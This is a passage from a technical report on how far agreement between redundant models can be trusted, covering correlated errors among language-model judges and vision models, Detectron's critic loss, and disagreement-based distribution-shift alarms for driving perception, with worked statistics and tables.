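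The flaw in Ginsberg and colleagues' loss shows up in a short calculation. Let y be the deployed model's answer on some input and qₖ the critic's probability for class k. With K classes, their loss for the new inputs is

−(1/(K − 1)) · Σ log qₖ, summed over every class k except y

Suppose that similar inputs occur in the training data, also with the correct label y. Let r be the weight of the training term on such inputs divided by the weight of the disagreement term. The combined loss is smallest when the critic gives y a probability of r/(1 + r) and splits the rest evenly among the other K − 1 classes. The critic's top answer is then y whenever r is above 1/(K − 1). If the critic maximised the true count instead, it would contradict y whenever r is below 1.

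With five classes and r = 0.5, the critic gives y a probability of 33% and each other class 17%, so it still predicts y when it should predict another class. With two classes, 1/(K − 1) equals 1 and this problem doesn't occur, so Detectron's results on Camelyon17 and the two-class heart-disease task are unaffected.

Marchant and colleagues replace the loss with −log(1 − q_y), which penalises only the probability given to y. In the example, y still gets 33%, but the critic can put the other 67% on a single class and predict that class instead of y. They prove that minimising this loss also maximises the true disagreement. That claim seems to have a gap, because the loss depends only on q_y. A critic that splits the 67% evenly reaches the same minimum and still predicts y. The new loss probably works better in practice because each gradient step raises the other classes in proportion to the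 probabilities they already have, which favours a single alternative.

They tested both losses inside Detectron on the heart-disease records, now with the original five severity levels, and repeated each test 500 times. Each score is the probability that a shifted batch ranks above an unshifted one.

| New inputs | Original loss | Repaired loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
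| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The repair helped most with small batches, where Detectron is most useful to operators. It also improved the error bounds, producing more disagreement than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of image shift and model. If a critic finds too little disagreement, the upper bound on error is too low, and an operator would trust the model too much. Even with the repair, the true error exceeded the strictest bounds more often than it should have.

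### A critic trained afterwards and channels fixed beforehand

A critic's disagreement rises after a shift because the operator trains it on the shifted inputs, so the rise is not evidence that engineered diversity between existing channels has lasted. Two fixed channels disagree on the new inputs only as much as their earlier training happened to make them, and on Camelyon17 this disagreement was almost useless as an alarm. A D-BAT ensemble is also fixed once training ends, so its disagreement in use depends on how closely the designer's unlabelled data resembled the shifted inputs.

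Fixed channels can flag a single input as soon as it arrives, while Detectron needs a batch, the original training data and time to train several critics. Disagreement between two fixed channels gives only a lower bound on error. Their average error is at least half their disagreement rate, but it could be far higher. Trained critics can give an upper bound. If the most contradictory critic that fits the training data disagrees with a model on 30% of the shifted inputs, the model's error is at most 30%, provided that some classifier of the critic's type is right on both the old data and the new.

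## Separately developed language and vision models

In the previous sections, a single team usually trained all the ensemble members and varied the training to make them differ. A team can instead use models from different companies, which differ in architecture, training data and training method. These models may still have a lot in common, because companies collect much of their training text and images from the same public sources.

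### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used model answers stored by two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong (S/B in the notation of the first section).

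Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that are both wrong would match a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, random choice would give a match rate of 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42% of the time. If model 2 is also wrong on half of model 1's errors, coverage is 83% at a match rate of one third and 70% at a match rate of 60%.

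More accurate models matched more often. Kim, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will match 60% of the time on Helm. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two points. On HuggingFace, higher accuracy raises the prediction less, from 40% to 45%, and a shared company or architecture adds seven or eight points. Some of the matching may come from the questions. For instance, if an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on answers that it marks as wrong.

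Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates when one model marks another's answers. The marked model's score is then its agreement with the judge, 1 − D, which exceeds its true accuracy by

e₁ − D = B + S − e₂

where e₂ is the judge's error rate. Suppose the judge errs on 10% of questions, both models err on 8%, and they give the same wrong answer on 5%. The marked model's score is then three points too high. A model that errs on only 4% of questions always scores too low with this judge, by at least two points, because B and S can't exceed 4%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

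Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked the same question with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected of independent models:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree on a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1) of the questions when each question has k options. Two such models that are 80% accurate would agree on 65% of four-option questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of their single answers.

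Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. To avoid counting copies and descendants, they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions and seemed to persist across architectures. These are correlations, and they point out that showing causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

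### Shared errors among frontier models

Both studies date from the first half of 2025. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model acted as a judge that decides which of two responses is better. With only two possible verdicts, S = B. If two judges have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then S = e² + ρe(1 − e), and

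coverage = (1 − e)(1 − ρ)

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the average accuracy and correlation of each group of judges. The first three columns of figures are for 400 pairs from RewardBench, and the last three are for 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety.

| Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Coverage | Accuracy | Error correlation | Coverage |
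|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 71% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 50% | 65% | 0.32 | 44% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 53% | 65% | 0.29 | 46% |

On RewardBench, the three best judges caught the smallest share of one another's errors, even though they came from three companies. But any two of them were both wrong on only about 5% of the pairs, compared with 16% for two open-weight judges. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 1.4 for these three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a majority vote of the three was right on 68% of pairs, below their individual average of 71%.

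Hossain and colleagues could not find the cause. Adjusting for how hard each RewardBench pair was for the open-weight models left the correlation between frontier models unchanged. Fine-tuning three open-weight models with reinforcement learning on preferences slightly lowered the correlation.

Although the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, pairing one of each adds little. By the same arithmetic, replacing a second frontier judge with an open-weight one raises the share of the first judge's errors on which the two disagree only from about 52% to 57%. The open-weight judge also makes so many errors of its own that disagreements triple, from 11% to 35% of the pairs, and the frontier judge is right in about four-fifths of those disagreements.

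Average correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model in a panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 frontier models in its pool were wrong on 16 of 480 mixed questions and on 6 of 200 harder ones. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations (0.46 and 0.38) predicted far fewer such failures, even with only one model per company. Matching the observed rates would require correlations of 0.88 and 0.64.

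### When wrong answers scatter

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a threshold above which agreement guarantees that an answer is correct. It assumes that each answer to a question is an independent draw from some distribution, and calls the wrong answers diffuse at level L if no single one receives more than 1/L of the total wrong probability. No wrong answer can then have a probability above 1/L, so any answer that does must be correct. At L = 2, an answer with more than half of the probability must be correct. At L = 1, all the errors can fall on one alternative, so no level of agreement is a guarantee.

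Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by redrawing charts in eight styles and asking three vision-language models questions about them. The draws are therefore one model's answers to eight versions of the same chart, and extending the argument to separate models requires treating each model as a draw. On charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold between 67% and 75%. But a median gives no guarantee, because half of those charts had a lower L.

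The Helm figures point to a similar level of concentration. Two models that are both wrong would give the same answer 60% of the time if about 75% of the wrong answers to every question fell on one option and the rest were split evenly, which corresponds to an L of 1.3.

The threshold also applies to the underlying distribution, and a handful of answers gives a poor estimate of it. If three models guess at random among four options, at least two agree 62.5% of the time, giving the winning answer a share of at least two-thirds.

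*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) calculates how often a whole panel of models agrees on a wrong answer. It assumes that errors are correlated because questions vary in difficulty, and that a model that errs picks the most popular wrong answer with probability s. All M models then give that answer with probability sᴹ times the probability that they all err. If four models are each right on 80% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, all four err on 3.3% of questions. They all give the same wrong answer on 2.1% of questions if s is 0.9, but on only 0.03% if s is 0.3. Error correlation alone is therefore not enough for an operator to judge how far to trust unanimity.

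Liu compared the model with the answers of a panel drawn from four companies. The last column below is a lower limit calculated from the other two columns, because the panel can't be unanimously right on more questions than its most common answer gets right.

| Benchmark | Most common answer right | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 0.4% | at least 0.4% |
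| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 4.0% | at least 5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 3.0% | at least 8% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 14.3% | at least 24% |

Liu describes the rate of unanimous errors as near zero on maths and higher on science, but it was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The rate was zero on two other maths contests, which had only 30 problems each. Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide, whereas wrong answers to an open maths problem can be almost any number.

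*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same concentration within single models and, more tentatively, across companies. On 77% of GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 attempts, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a small exploratory check, the two smaller of three Claude models picked the same wrong options as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

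### Four vision models and an eye chart

To test people who can't read Roman letters, opticians use a chart on which the letter E points left, right, up or down. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave such charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their consumer chat interfaces. On four charts every E pointed the same way, and on two the directions were mixed. A seventh chart of ordinary letters served as a control. They ran each model in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and collected 50,420 single-letter readings across the eight combinations.

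Accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini in fast mode to 97.0% for GPT in fast mode. Wasif and colleagues then pooled the readings from all models, modes and operators, took the most common direction for each letter as the consensus, and measured how often each combination matched it. Agreement with the consensus correlated with accuracy at 0.998. GPT in fast mode matched the consensus on 97.2% of letters, Grok on 67.7% (accuracy 64.1%) and Gemini on 44.2%.

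This result follows almost automatically, because the two rates can differ only on letters where the consensus is wrong. The correlation therefore shows that the consensus was right on most letters, which Wasif and colleagues could establish only because they had the answers. They acknowledge that the match is slightly higher because each combination contributed to the consensus used to score it.

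The consensus was mostly correct even though some models failed badly. On the chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini read no letters correctly in fast mode, while GPT read 96.6%. Most of Claude's errors, on this chart and overall, were readings of "down", while most of Gemini's errors across all charts were readings of "right". When models make different errors, the correct answer can still win, as Khanbayov and Kurban argue. If Claude and Grok had shared Gemini's bias toward "right", the consensus on the left-pointing chart would have been "right", making Gemini look like one of the best readers and GPT the worst.

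Wasif and colleagues raise this danger about the chart on which every E points right, the way the letter normally appears in print. The models' accuracies on this chart range from 88% to 100%, but a model that answers "right" whenever it is unsure would also do well without reading the chart. If the models share that tendency, their consensus is correct for the wrong reason, and a good result on this chart is no evidence that the consensus would be correct on others.

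Their data only partly support a shared tendency to answer "right". Grok in fast mode fits this pattern, since 73% of its wrong answers were "right", and so does Gemini in both modes. The pattern doesn't fit GPT in reasoning mode, whose wrong answers were mostly "up" and came largely from the right-pointing chart.

As a safeguard, they recommend checking which direction each model favours. They measured this from the models' errors, which requires knowing the correct answers. Without those answers, an operator could count how often a model reports each direction, but this reveals a bias only if the operator knows how common each direction is.

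### Models that share one representation

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general limit on what agreement can reveal. They assume that several AI agents respond to an item only through a shared representation Z, which keeps some of the item's features and drops the rest. The agents' outputs therefore can't depend on the dropped features, even if the correct answer does.

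If the correct answer is "yes" for a fraction η of the items with a given Z, any rule for combining the agents' outputs errs on at least the smaller of η and 1 − η of those items, however many agents share the representation. The pattern of outputs also doesn't depend on η, so the agents agree equally often whether their consensus is right or wrong.

A hypothetical version of the collapsed-lung example shows both. Suppose two models rely only on whether an X-ray shows a chest tube, and half of the X-rays show one. Each model predicts "collapsed" for 95% of the X-rays with a tube and 5% of those without, and within each group the two models' predictions are independent. At the first hospital, 98% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, as do 2% of those without. At the second, which also has many untreated patients, the figures are 60% and 40%.

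| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Error rate of each model | 6.8% | 41.0% |
| Error coverage | 70% | 12% |
| Lowest error rate any vote could reach | 2% | 40% |

A doctor who looks at the whole X-ray would diagnose it the same way at either hospital, so this is a covariate shift. But the models use only the tube, and what the tube indicates about the diagnosis has changed, so for them it works like a concept shift.

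The second result needs only weak assumptions, because one can always choose Z to be the list of the agents' outputs. Whatever the models, their outputs alone cannot establish their accuracy. In one of Chang and Zhang's examples, three AI reviewers put forward 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The reviewers could have made the same choices if the experts had accepted none of the 200 or all of them. An operator who infers accuracy from agreement is also assuming something else, such as independent errors or the matching lines that Baek and colleagues measured with labelled data. Chang and Zhang propose that people judge a random sample of the items that the agents did not pass on. The sample size needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the number of agents.

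The first result matters only if separate companies' models share a representation. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite research that translates one language model's internal representations into another's, which suggests some convergence. That convergence appears incomplete, since GPT could read an eye chart that Claude and Gemini could not.

### Hard questions and real shifts

Outsiders don't know exactly what commercial models trained on, so they can't sort questions into in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The leaderboard studies, Liu's panel, Ding's check and the pool of 15 models all used hard questions, with no matching set of familiar ones. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues' two datasets allow a rough comparison. The error rate of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was 3.6 times as high on PKU-SafeRLHF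 as on RewardBench, but by the formula above their disagreement was only about 2.5 times as high (16.5% versus 6.5%). The datasets differ in subject and labels as well as difficulty, and neither is known to be closer to the models' training data.

Questions on obscure subjects are closer to an unfamiliar input. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions (5.7%). Forecasting is closer to a shift in time, if the events happened after training ended. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers may have leaked into training. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation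 is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give 60% to an event that doesn't happen make the same error, whether or not they share a bias.

The eye-chart test includes one case of the same model run under different conditions. With the fuller of two prompts, Claude read 98.6% of the letters correctly through its API but only 71.7% through the chat interface in fast mode. Almost all of the loss came from the upward-pointing chart. The chat interface may have resized the images, added instructions or used another version of the model. Using GPT as a second channel would have caught this failure, because it disagreed with Claude on at least 96.6% of the letters on that chart in fast mode.

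Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment has the clearest shift, though it also involves only one model. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on its own majority answers for five types of chart and tested it on two other types. In all five runs, the model's answers on the new types agreed with each other more after fine-tuning, but the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points.

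## Comparing redundant perception channels as a shift alarm

Khanbayov and Kurban knew that their model was becoming less accurate while its answers agreed more, because they had the correct answers. A car driving into fog has none, but it can carry a second network that reads the same road. Designers can then treat a rise in disagreement between the two as an alarm that conditions have moved away from the training data. The design has four parts:

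1. Two or more networks read each frame, from one camera or from separate sensors.
2. A comparator matches their outputs and records whether they agree.
3. A counter adds up the disagreements over a window of frames.
4. If the count passes a threshold, the system starts a fallback, such as alerting the driver, slowing down or, for an aircraft on a taxiway, stopping.

A comparator can also act on a single conflict, for instance by braking whenever either network reports a pedestrian. It uses the window to detect the shift, which cannot be identified from a single frame.

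### Disagreement between boxes and between steering angles

Two classifiers disagree when they give different labels. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so the comparator must first match the boxes that describe the same object. Nagao and Machida match two boxes if they have the same class and the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. An object that only one network detects counts as a disagreement. If one network detects five objects, the other detects four, and three of them match, the networks disagree on three of six objects.

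The disagreement rate depends on whether it is measured per object or per frame. If two networks disagree on 8% of objects, independently for each object, they disagree on at least one object in 34% of frames that contain five objects, so a threshold chosen for objects is unsuitable for frames.

Nagao and Machida tested detectors on 2,000 images per camera from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For each pair of versions, they report how often at least one is right about an object and how often both are. The difference is the disagreement rate, the share of objects on which exactly one version is wrong. The other rates in the table are derived from the same two figures.

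| Pair | Average error | Disagreement | Shared errors | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 20% | 25% | 7% | 64% |
| FCOS and YOLOv11n | 18% | 21% | 7% | 59% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 19% | 18% | 10% | 48% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 19% | 9% | 15% | 23% |
| YOLOv8n on two cameras 30 cm apart | 19% | 8% | 16% | 20% |

All five pairs make about the same number of errors. Detectors with different designs expose far more of each other's errors than do two versions of YOLO or one YOLO network run on two cameras. They also disagree more in ordinary driving, which makes an alarm harder to tune because the number of disagreements varies more from window to window.

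Two steering networks almost never output exactly the same angle, so the comparator needs either a tolerance, such as two degrees, or a measure of spread, such as the variance of the angles. With a measure of spread, the alarm tracks its size instead of counting conflicts.

### The arithmetic of a window

Suppose two networks disagree on 8% of normal frames, and the comparator checks separate windows of 200 frames, which last 20 seconds at ten frames a second. If the frames are independent, a window contains 16 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 3.8. A threshold three standard deviations above the average is 27.5 disagreements, or 13.8% of the window, so the alarm sounds at 28.

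If a shift doubles disagreement to 16%, as in the example in the first section, the count rises to an average of 32, with a standard deviation of 5.2. About 81% of windows then reach the alarm threshold of 28, and 96% of such shifts trigger an alarm within two windows. A smaller shift, to 12% disagreement, triggers an alarm in only 22% of windows.

If the count were normally distributed, it would exceed its mean by three standard deviations or more with probability 0.135%, which gives one false alarm in 741 windows, or about one every four hours. Its true distribution has a longer upper tail, and the exact binomial probability of 28 or more disagreements is 0.28%, which gives about one false alarm every two hours. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that monitors can cause frequent driver take-overs, so even this rate could be too high for a system meant to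 drive unattended.

Longer windows separate the two rates better. With 400 frames, the three-sigma threshold falls to 12.1% and the alarm catches 98% of windows after the shift to 16%, but each window takes 40 seconds. At 30 mph, a car covers about 270 metres in 20 seconds and 540 in 40. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off for aerial images. Detection generally improved with window size, although one statistical test worked well even with the smallest window. Some methods could take too long to reach a decision to be usable on a drone.

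The normal disagreement rate is an average over driving conditions. If the networks disagree on 4% of frames on motorways and 12% in cities, the overall rate could be 8%, but 22% of city windows would exceed the threshold. If the training data included cities, city driving is not a distribution shift, so the car would raise a false alarm about every 90 seconds in town.

### Why video frames are weak evidence

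Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a disagreement in one frame usually recurs in the next. If a car waits for three seconds behind a van that only one network classifies as a truck, that single van produces 30 disagreements, enough to set off the alarm.

In a simple model, the correlation between frames is r for neighbours, r² for frames two apart, and so on. The variance of the count in a long window is then about (1 + r)/(1 − r) times what it would be for independent frames. For r = 0.6 the factor is 4, so 200 frames give as much evidence as 50 independent ones. The standard deviation of the disagreement rate doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 points, and the old threshold of 13.8% is now only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. By the normal approximation, about 6.7% of unshifted windows exceed it, or one false alarm every five minutes.

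Restoring the three-sigma margin requires raising the threshold to 19.5%. The alarm then catches only about a quarter of windows after the shift to 16%. At r = 0.9, the 200 frames are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Instead of relying on such a model, a designer can measure how the count varies between whole recorded drives. The comparator could also count each physical object once, or sample frames far enough apart to be nearly independent. But 200 independent disputes take longer to collect than 200 frames, so the alarm would be slower.

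### Disagreement on the approach to a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors tried to recognise it. Two were YOLO networks and three were transformer-based detectors from the DETR family, all trained on the same public image collection. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence that the object was a stop sign, with any confidence below 0.20 set to zero. They first tested 972 combinations of weather, sun height and objects in front of the sign, then another 1,056 that included more severe ones.

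The average confidence had to reach 0.75 while the car was still 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average passed this level early, and disagreement shrank as the car approached. Fog and a low sun degraded the detectors most.

The timing of disagreement matters in several of the difficult runs. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. The disagreement was wide between about 25 and 10 metres. The standard deviation of five non-negative confidences is at most twice their average, so when the average is near zero, the five networks agree that there is no sign. In a similar run in daytime rain, the average at the stopping distance was about 0.05, so the standard deviation could not exceed 0.10. In both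 runs, the networks began to disagree substantially only after the car should have started braking.

Those last 15 metres take about 1.1 seconds, or 11 frames. Even if a two-network comparator recorded a disagreement in every one, the 200-frame window would contain a total of about 26 disagreements, just below the alarm threshold.

Disagreement gave an earlier warning in heavy rain and fog at dusk, with a tree partly covering the sign. The average confidence was 0.70 at the stopping distance, and the spread was wide over nearly the whole approach. When the researchers altered the sign's colour, texture and contrast in clear weather, the networks disagreed at first, with an average confidence of about 0.65. Then, between 34.55 and 31.55 metres, the average dropped to 0.15 and the spread narrowed, which an alarm based on the spread would have registered as an improvement.

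Vassilev and colleagues used disagreement to measure sensitivity, but their test of a safe approach depended on average confidence, so their case studies give no rate of false or missed alarms.

### Ensembles that predict when a car will leave the road

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) counted alarms in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained copies of one steering network from different random weights on images of sunny driving, and used the variance of the copies' steering angles as the alarm signal. They tested the ensemble on recordings from an earlier study in the Udacity driving simulator, which included 265 failures in which the car left the track. A separately trained copy of the network, not the ensemble, had steered the car in these recordings.

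They took the highest variance in each short window and fitted a distribution to the values from sunny drives. For the ensembles, they set the threshold so that one normal window in 1,000 should raise an alarm. With one-second windows, that means a false alarm about every 17 minutes of normal driving.

The table compares the ensembles with two alarms that do not use disagreement. SelfOracle trains a network to reconstruct normal camera images and raises an alarm when its reconstruction is poor. ThirdEye looks at which parts of the image the steering network relies on. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the alarm predicted, averaged over warning windows of one, two and three seconds. The moderate set had milder rain, fog and snow without the strong changes in light. The last column shows results for faulty networks in sunny weather.

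| Alarm | Extreme weather and night (precision / recall) | Moderate weather (precision / recall) | Faulty networks (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42% / 100% | 96% / 92% | 100% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% |

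According to the abstract, ensembles catch most failures without any false alarms. That holds for 50 networks in extreme weather. With five or ten networks in the same conditions, more than half of the alarms were false, and SelfOracle had better precision with slightly lower recall. The ensembles were much better in moderate weather. SelfOracle missed many failures of the faulty networks, perhaps because the sunny images still looked normal.

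Failures were harder to predict further in advance. In moderate weather, the five-network ensemble predicted every failure in the one-second test but only 70% in the three-second test, where 28% of its alarms were false. The missed 30% are important because earlier work in the same simulator found that three seconds are enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph.

The figures are uncertain for two reasons. Grewal and colleagues chose each method's best confidence threshold using the test results, which favours every method in the table. They also say in one place that they counted false alarms in sunny control drives and in another that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. An operator can't convert the precision into false alarms per hour without knowing which windows they counted.

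Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and 50 took 17.7 milliseconds, so computing time need not rule out an ensemble of networks this small, though a production car's detectors are much larger.

### Alarms that do not compare networks

A monitor can also look for a change in the images themselves. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a small network to say which of two images is more recent. One image comes from a held-back set of old data and the other from the latest run. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each guess:

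- a correct guess multiplies the score by e/(0.5 + 0.5e) = 1.46;
- a wrong guess multiplies it by 1/(0.5 + 0.5e) = 0.54.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100, which takes 13 correct guesses in a row. Without a shift, the two outcomes are equally likely and the expected score stays at 1. The score is then a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

The test used a simulated aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway by camera. The network that estimated its position was trained only on images from clear mornings, and the monitor was trained on morning and afternoon images. When evening images arrived in time order, the monitor raised an alarm after 14.45 taxiing runs on average and detected the shift in all 100 trials. An older method that also uses a martingale took 161 runs and missed 34 shifts. In 300 trials without a shift, the new monitor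 raised two false alarms, within its 1% limit. It also detected a knocked camera in every trial, after 21.8 runs on average.

These delays are counted in taxiing runs, not frames. Each run produces about 30 images, but the monitor samples only one, because images from the same run are highly correlated and many unusual frames may provide no more evidence than one. Luo and colleagues say that the monitor is not meant to trigger an intervention within a run. A fleet of aircraft could collect 14 runs quickly, but a single car entering fog could not. In a hardware test with gradual change, the researchers added a white strip to a robot's docking target after each run, and the alarm came at run 21, before the robot failed at run 30.

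The guarantee covers only false alarms. With these multipliers, the score grows in the long run only if more than 62% of the guesses are correct. A shift that lets the network guess correctly 58% of the time could therefore go undetected indefinitely, unless retraining on new images improves its guesses. The monitor also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, since the network could recognise a new paint scheme as easily as darkness.

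Hindy and colleagues ran two shift monitors at once, one on the camera images and one on the system's estimates of its position. A noisy sensor changes the images but should not change the distribution of positions, while a new airport changes both. Together, the monitors identified the correct type of shift in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. An operator who knows the cause can replace the sensor in the first case and collect new training data in the second.

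A single network's confidence can also trigger an alarm over a window of inputs. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) sets confidence cut-offs and uses in-distribution data to calculate the smallest share of inputs that should pass each one. The alarm sounds if too few inputs in a window pass. This is the comparator's counting rule applied to one network. On ImageNet with added shifts, it was more powerful overall than the statistical tests in the comparison and needed far less computation. But it would miss inputs on which the network is confidently wrong.

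### When the alarm never sounds

The two networks in the worked example normally disagree on 8% of frames. If a shift again raises each network's error rate from 5% to 20%, but shared errors rise from 1% to 16% instead of 12%, disagreement is 2 × (20 − 16) = 8%, the same as before the shift.

| In a window of 200 frames | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each network | 10 | 40 |
| Errors that both make | 2 | 32 |
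| Disagreements | 16 | 16 |
| Error coverage | 80% | 20% |

The count has the same distribution as before, so the alarm sounds no more often than it would by chance. Longer windows and better statistics don't help, because disagreement hasn't changed. But on frames where the networks agree, the error rate has risen from 1.1% to 17.4%.

The last two rows of the detector table show real detectors close to the state after the shift. YOLOv8n on two neighbouring cameras had 19% errors, 16% shared errors and 8% disagreement. These rates describe the pair on those images and were not caused by a shift. However, two detectors this similar to each other that started out more accurate could reach the same state after a shift.

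When two detectors miss the same object, the error is especially hard to notice because neither list contains the object. Separate sensors reduce the risk but can still fail together. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can simultaneously overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Safety violations became significantly more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults that arise before the networks receive the data, such as a frozen frame, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

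If both networks read the same frozen frame and agree on it, the disagreement count falls to zero. A window of 200 independent normal frames would almost always contain at least one disagreement, so a comparator that also checks for abnormally low counts could catch this fault. It would not catch the silent case above, where the count stays normal.

Detectron's newly trained critics might detect the silent case, and so might a recency monitor, if the shift visibly changes the images. Neither would have identified an altered stop sign in time for the car to brake.

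### What a safety argument would have to measure

No record of the disagreement rate can exclude the silent case, however long the record is. A safety argument has to include labelled data from the conditions in which the system might operate. It would need to measure:

- the error rate of each channel and the rate of shared errors, separately for fog, night, low sun, glare, worn sensors and combinations of these;
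- objects that every channel misses, using labels from the simulator or from people, because labels from a similar network could miss the same objects;
- shared errors at the distance at which the vehicle must act, since the five stop-sign detectors agreed at 25 metres and disagreed later;
- the variation of the disagreement count between whole drives, to set a threshold that allows for correlated frames and for differences between cities and motorways;
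- the time from the start of a shift to the alarm, compared with the time the fallback needs;
- causes that the channels share, including training data, sensors, power supply and the software that delivers the images.

The first of these can be turned into a requirement. To catch 95% of shifted windows of independent frames with a threshold of 13.8%, the networks must disagree on about 18.3% of frames. If each network errs on 20% of frames, shared errors must stay below about 10.9% of frames, which requires a coverage of at least 46%. A shift that raises each network's error rate to only 10% would require a coverage of about 91%, which few pairs in this report approach. The designer must either tolerate the smaller shift or find another way to detect it.

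Labels are expensive, and many frames from one scene count as little more than one observation. If 3,000 independent scenes in fog contain no shared error, the 95% upper limit on the shared-error rate is about one in 1,000 scenes. This limit does not apply to weather that was not in the test.

Developers would like to avoid much of this testing by validating each channel separately and multiplying the failure rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows this only if they first analyse whether the channels are independent, or if they use a statistical model that includes the dependence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensor principles can often minimise common causes of poor performance but cannot eliminate them. Even weak dependence matters when failures are rare. If two independent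 channels each fail in one scene in 10,000, both fail in one scene in 100 million. An error correlation of 0.01 raises the joint failure rate to about one in a million.
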